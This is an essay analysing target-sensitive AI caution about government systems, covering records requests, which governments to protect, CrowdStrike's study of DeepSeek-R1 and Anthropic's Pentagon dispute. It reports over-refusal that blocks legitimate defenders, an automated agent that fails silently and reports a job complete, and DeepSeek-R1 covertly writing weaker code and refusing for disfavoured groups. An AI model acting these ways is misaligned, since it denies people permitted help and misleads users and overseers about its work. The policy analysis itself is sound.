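If the agency also has its own security team, with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that everybody misses it is about 2% with ten outsiders and 7% with five. Losing five outsiders adds only about 4 percentage points to the risk at this agency, compared with 22 at the agency without a security team. A target-sensitive policy that discourages outsiders would therefore do the most damage at the agencies whose weakness is the main argument for the policy.

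Finding flaws is useful only if somebody fixes them. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, said that owners had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos. He also said that much of the work state and local governments need is basic and doesn't require the most advanced models. A congressman worried that a county might receive the same list of flaws as a technology company and have no realistic way to keep up (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

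The help that a small county needs most, such as instructions for installing an update or turning off an unused service, is also the least dangerous kind, because it gives an attacker almost nothing. Broad refusals are therefore harder to justify, but so is giving every volunteer a model that writes exploits.

At the same hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a new presidential order on access to advanced models. Guariglia warned that companies on good terms with the administration could get the best security tools while others remained exposed. AI companies' own access programmes carry a similar risk, even when their staff are fair, because organisations that already have lawyers and certificates can qualify more easily.

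### Requests that burden an office without breaking the law

Some lawful requests about public bodies still do harm. A person using a model can write a detailed public records request in a minute, but a clerk may need three hours to answer it. Two hundred such requests would take one clerk fifteen weeks of full-time work. In the late summer of 2022, election offices across the United States received large numbers of near-identical records requests after the businessman Mike Lindell urged supporters to ask for voting data. Staff had to answer them while preparing for the November elections.

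Downloading public records can also prompt an investigation. In 2008 the activist Aaron Swartz used a free trial at public libraries to download about 2.7 million public documents from PACER, the federal courts' paid records service, and gave them to an archive that anyone could read. The government suspended the trial and the FBI investigated, but it closed the case without charges.

Supporters of extra caution have a valid point, unrelated to hacking, that information requests can strain small public offices. The person asking does almost none of the work, and a town with one clerk can't quickly hire another. But legislators addressed this problem long before chatbots. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, a public body can refuse vexatious requests and those that would cost more than £450 to answer, or £600 for central government. Its staff know how busy they are and how many requests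 they have received, while a model has only the one letter in front of it to go on.

Comments on proposed rules are a harder case. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student had submitted 7.7 million under invented names. A model should refuse to help produce fake comments because they are deceptive.

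Suppose instead that 5,000 real residents each ask a model to help them object to a new road, and every letter is honest. Officials could once sort identical form letters into a single pile, but these letters are all worded differently, so someone has to read each one. No resident has done anything wrong, and a model that refused the five-thousandth request would be silencing a citizen because of what the neighbours had done.

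The better response is to help in a way that makes less work for the office. A model can check whether the records are already online and suggest requesting an index before requesting everything. It can refuse to send the same request two hundred times. None of this needs a rule about government, since a small charity would deserve the same consideration if someone demanded copies of all its correspondence.

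### Questions and partial answers

Supporters of extra caution can reply that a model can be cautious without refusing. It could ask a researcher which parts of a county's portal the county's policy covers, or explain how to fix a type of flaw without writing an attack. If being questioned takes away a twentieth of the benefit an honest person came for, questioning a hundred honest people loses only as much benefit as refusing five of them.

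That reply is right about many requests, provided the question can improve the answer. Asking which pages are in scope helps an honest tester stay within the rules. But an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that an automated defender can meet a refusal, fail silently and report the job as complete.

Partial answers don't always help. Advice to "consult a professional" is no use to a professional, and the residents' group can't run half a script. The city's web team, though, could do a great deal with a list of faults, even without the corrected code.

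In 2025 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge different ways of declining a request, and found that giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The study measured how people felt, and the participants weren't trying to secure a server. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts full and partial refusals separately, but it treats both as failures and doesn't measure the cost of either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* counts flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers together.

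No published study appears to have compared how much time defenders, auditors or volunteers lose when a model refuses, asks about scope or gives a partial answer. Organisers of the student contest could test this by assigning each team a model that responds in one of these ways, then comparing how long the teams take to secure their machines. If half the prompts described the machines as a county's and half as a shop's, the experiment would also show how much delay extra caution about public systems adds.

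## Which governments would the rule protect?

A rule that protects "government systems" has to specify which governments it covers, and a developer with customers around the world can't avoid that question. Jones and colleagues put government on their red list without naming a country, but they tested only American companies' models against American sites. They didn't try to settle the "normative complexities" of how an American model should treat foreign systems, or how a foreign model should treat American ones.

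A government might run good hospitals and also censor the press. Its health ministry might run a booking system for patients, while its information ministry keeps a database of banned articles, blocked keywords and the people who posted them. A stranger could ask an AI model to find flaws in both systems.

### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule would protect all governments alike. The developer then wouldn't have to rank regimes, which nobody has authorized it to do, and the model wouldn't have to judge a state's legitimacy from a few lines of text. Both systems would get extra caution. One reason to include the censorship database is that a thief who published it would expose everyone it names. But it is hard to defend giving a tool of repression more protection than a private payroll firm.

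A developer could instead protect only its home state and that state's allies. The developer operates under its home state's laws, and officials there can confirm that a test is authorised or act on a warning. Citizens might also object if a company in their country guarded an enemy army's network as carefully as their own army's. But protection would then depend on foreign policy. In the example, the country's censors and patients would both get extra protection if it were an ally, and neither would if it were a rival.

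The home-state rule would also work badly if every developer adopted it. American models would be more careful with American systems and Chinese models with Chinese ones, so an attacker targeting either country could use the other's models.

The remaining choice is to protect public services that people depend on, but not instruments of repression. A patient who misses an operation suffers just as much under a dictatorship as in a democracy. An AI model would therefore treat requests about a dictatorship's hospital systems with extra caution, but not requests about its censorship database.

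| Rule | Hospital booking system | Censorship database |
|---|---|---|
| All governments | Extra caution | Extra caution |
| Home state and allies | Extra caution only if the country is an ally | Extra caution only if the country is an ally |
| Public services | Extra caution | Ordinary caution |

Some government systems support both public services and repression. Officials can use the same population register to pay pensions and to help the police find dissidents. The censorship and health ministries may also share servers, so an attack on the censors could stop a hospital from booking patients. And if a model helped anyone who called a target repressive, any attacker could get help by making that claim.

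A developer can avoid most of these problems by listing the services it protects, without also listing regimes or systems that deserve less protection. The register qualifies because people need it to get their pensions, even if the police also use it. Systems that aren't listed still have the protection that every computer has. Anthropic's usage policy already works roughly this way. It lists healthcare systems but not censorship systems, and its general ban on unauthorised access covers both in any country. Listing services handles the two systems better than either rule based on governments.

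### DeepSeek and disfavoured groups

A model can also treat people differently for political reasons without a written rule about whom to protect. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave models 50 programming tasks and varied details about the client that didn't affect the task. The client might be a bank or a government organisation, for example, or be based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike tested each task with 121 combinations of wording and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model then rated the security of each answer.

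With no added details in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so DeepSeek-R1's baseline was reasonably good. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though these figures give 43%.

In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had sign-up forms and an administrator's panel, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

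DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model itself. In some cases, its written reasoning included a plan for a full answer before it refused.

The study collected only 250 answers for each combination, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, while the baseline rate would give about 48. With 121 combinations, chance alone could produce one or two gaps of that size. The result is more convincing because CrowdStrike also found significantly weaker code for Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The model that rated the answers agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random rating errors would tend to hide a real difference, but if the word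 "Uyghur" affected the ratings, it could create a false one.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a September entry in an AI incident database, describes nearly twice as many flaws in code for some groups. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This supports the finding but doesn't independently replicate it, because the same team used the same methods.

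CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. As a possible explanation, it suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

DeepSeek-R1 gave worse help because of who would benefit from it, whereas a target-sensitive policy calls for more caution because of who might be harmed. A secure website for a Uyghur community hurts nobody, so preventing harm can't justify giving it weaker code. A thief could, however, use a list of flaws in a hospital's booking system to hurt patients. Insecure code is also harder to notice than a refusal. Someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but someone who gets insecure code may publish it and put its users at risk.

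A home-state rule can blur this distinction. If the rival country's hospital asks a model to check its own booking system, the hospital is both the possible victim and the user. If the model gives less help because of the hospital's nationality, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the Uyghur website, it makes patients less safe.

### When the developer works for a government

A developer that sells to governments may find it hard to treat them all alike. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example. Anthropic considered whether an agency was under independent and democratic oversight when choosing which governments could have such terms.

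That criterion sensibly favours accountable governments. But it concerns governments as users, and a government that qualifies might use a model against another country's public systems. The December 2025 exceptions kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations", but Anthropic didn't explain there whether lawful spying by an intelligence agency would count as malicious. The exceptions also covered only models in a lower risk class, so they don't settle the terms for newer ones.

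Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, relays a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, helping it use Mythos for offensive operations. The newspaper's sources thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* reports that the Pentagon has also talked with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and utilities.

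The home-state rule and the public-services rule conflict most sharply over power grids. A military planner may see a rival country's grid as a target, but the grid also keeps that country's hospitals running. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's highest access tier, so it has a say in who may use Claude to test such systems.

Anthropic has been more even-handed about censorship. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a ban on using its products to analyse or identify content for a government to censor, in any country where it permits their use. The current policy keeps the ban. Neither an authoritarian ministry nor one in an allied democracy can therefore use Claude to choose articles for its censorship database. The ban doesn't allow anyone to break into the database either. A developer can refuse both to work for censors and to help attack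 them, without ranking governments.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows that these commitments may do little to protect foreign systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic agreed, except for the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

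Neither exception would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to break into a foreign ministry's computers. The surveillance exception depends on nationality, so it protects Americans but not the foreign hospital's patients. The word "lawful" still provides some protection, because the laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals, but those laws offer much less protection against spying.

When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, the California court issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported another ruling for Anthropic in August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting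 of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law. In October, Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

Anthropic risked a great deal of business over two restrictions, so it is willing to resist its home government on some points. But a developer that insisted on protecting a rival country's public services might face a similar risk.

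A developer may also be unable to enforce such a promise. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that once the military deploys Claude through a partner's platform, Anthropic can't see how the military uses it or enforce the usage policy. Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, so any protection for foreign hospitals would depend on the model's training and the military's own rules. A developer can honestly promise that its public products will treat every country's hospitals alike, but it shouldn't imply that the promise covers systems it can't monitor.

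### Records requests, criticism and leaks

Critics of target-based caution worry that it will protect governments from scrutiny as well as attack. If a model treats the word "government" as a warning sign, it may give less help to someone who is drafting a records request, criticising a minister or asking about a leaked document. People under repressive governments would lose most, because they often have few other ways to find out what their officials are doing.

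Suppose somebody leaks part of the censorship database to a reporter, who asks a model to sort the banned keywords by subject. The reporter hasn't broken into anything, and the work would help the public understand what the government hides. But the model might refuse because the file came from a government system, or because it mistakes the request for the forbidden task of choosing content to censor.

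Anthropic's policy doesn't fully settle the reporter's case. The section on surveillance and censorship exempts journalism unless it serves a purpose the section forbids. The privacy section forbids collecting or soliciting confidential data without permission and has no exemption for journalism. A model that applied the privacy section strictly might refuse to work on any leak, whether from a ministry or a company.

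Claude may already give national security agencies more help with secret documents than it gives other users. Anthropic told the court in its brief that ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, while Claude Gov, its version for those agencies, handles such material better. An intelligence analyst could therefore get help with a document that a reporter's version would refuse to summarise, which is the kind of imbalance critics fear. However, Anthropic gave no refusal rate, and it was describing caution about secrecy, not about attacks on governments.

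Supporters can reply that a narrow rule about intrusion needn't affect any of this work. The rule could apply only when a request would help someone enter, damage or disable a system without permission. A records request does none of those things, and neither does sorting keywords from a file the reporter already has. A developer could also put the rule in a safeguard classifier that detects signs of intrusion, without training the main model to be wary of requests about governments.

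That reply works for the wording of the rule, but models don't always learn a rule as written. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models reacted to whether a request broadly resembled harmful ones. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, political associations affected the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ordinary programming tasks.

It is still unclear how models' refusals to help with records requests and leaked documents vary by country. CrowdStrike's 45% figure doesn't measure this, because it comes from programming tasks for a banned movement. The matched prompts in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* are a better starting point, because they are political requests that differ only in place and government.

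A developer could test for spread by training two copies of a model, one with the intrusion rule and one without. Both would receive the same records requests, critical articles and leaked documents, in versions about a ministry and versions about a company. Suppose the rule raised refusals from 2% to 6% for the ministry versions and from 2% to 3% for the company versions. The extra increase for ministries would be

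(6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 percentage points.

If an increase like that persisted across enough requests, it would be good evidence that the model was applying the rule to requests that don't involve intrusion. The developer would need just under 400 ministry requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 6%. Repeating the test with an ally, a rival and an invented country would show whether the model was protecting some governments from scrutiny more than others.

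The test should also measure the quality of the answers, since DeepSeek-R1 often gave worse help without refusing. A records request can fail because it leaves out the relevant dates or cites the wrong law. Graders could compare answers with country names removed, so that their views of a government don't affect the scores.
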